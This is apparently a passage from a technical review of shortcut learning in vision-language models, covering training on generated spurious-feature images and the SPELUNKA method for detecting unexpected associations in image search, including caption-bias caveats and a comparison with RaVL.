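| Original images with spurious features | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with spurious features | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

Training on the generated images roughly doubled accuracy on unseen correlations. Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general ability to look past the most prominent cue. The models' scores on ordinary questions also fell by 14 to 17 points, which the researchers take as a sign that shortcuts normally help the models.

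The models may instead have learned a new shortcut. In every training picture, the answer suggested by the most obvious feature is wrong, so a model could do well by rejecting that answer. This would also work on unseen correlations but fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. The generated pictures without the feature could again help distinguish the two explanations, because a model that had learned to look more carefully should remain accurate on them.

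### SPELUNKA: associations nobody anticipated

All of these test sets measure shortcuts that someone has already identified. *SPELUNKA* (October 2026) looks for unknown ones in image search, where there may be no correct answers to compare with. Its first stage, described earlier, turns captions into a yes-or-no label for every object, description or setting mentioned. The second stage ranks the images by their similarity to a search term and compares the best matches with the whole collection:

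$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top}}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

where $p_{\text{top}}(e)$ and $p_{\text{all}}(e)$ are the shares of the top-ranked images and of all images whose captions mention the term $e$. SPELUNKA reports a term if the difference is at least five points and repeated resampling of the data indicates that it is unlikely to be chance.

The search term "person" should match every image in a collection of face photographs about equally well, but one model, AIMv2, matched it more strongly to some images than others. Among its top matches, "Asian woman" was 18.7 points more common than in the whole collection, "Asian man" 16.9 points and "smiling" 12.3 points. Researchers repeated the search on a second set of faces to check that such patterns came from the models and not from the collection. Across several models, 14 of 15 associations had the same direction in both sets.

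The captions come from another model, which may have biases of its own. The paper argues that these cannot reverse the result. If the captioner mentions a feature in a share $\alpha$ of the images that contain it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't, the expected difference is

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}}(e)=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}(e)$$

so the sign is right whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. But this assumes that the captioner makes errors equally often in the top-ranked images and elsewhere. Suppose 30% of the images in both sets show a smile, and the captioner mentions 60% of the real smiles. If it also invents smiles in 10% of the other faces overall but in 20% of those at the top of the ranking, SPELUNKA would report a difference of 7 points where there is none. This could easily happen if the captioner and the search model learned similar associations from similar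 data.

In the paper's Waterbirds test, SPELUNKA extracted words such as "water" and "trees" from the captions. This shows only that the captioner detects backgrounds, not that the search model associates them with a type of bird.

In the comparison with other methods, a classifier used the features each method found to predict whether an image would be among the top 5% of matches. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 16 features, SPELUNKA averaged 0.93 over all the search terms. RaVL, which was designed to explain classification errors and had to be adapted to image search, scored between 0.61 and 0.75 on four of the terms. With only two features for the term "jewelry", SPELUNKA scored 0.56, barely above chance and below three of the four alternatives.

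A large difference does not mean the model has made a mistake. If rings are more common among the top matches for "jewelry", the model may simply treat rings as typical jewelry. SPELUNKA leaves people to judge whether an association is harmful, and measuring its effect on classification still requires a labeled test set.
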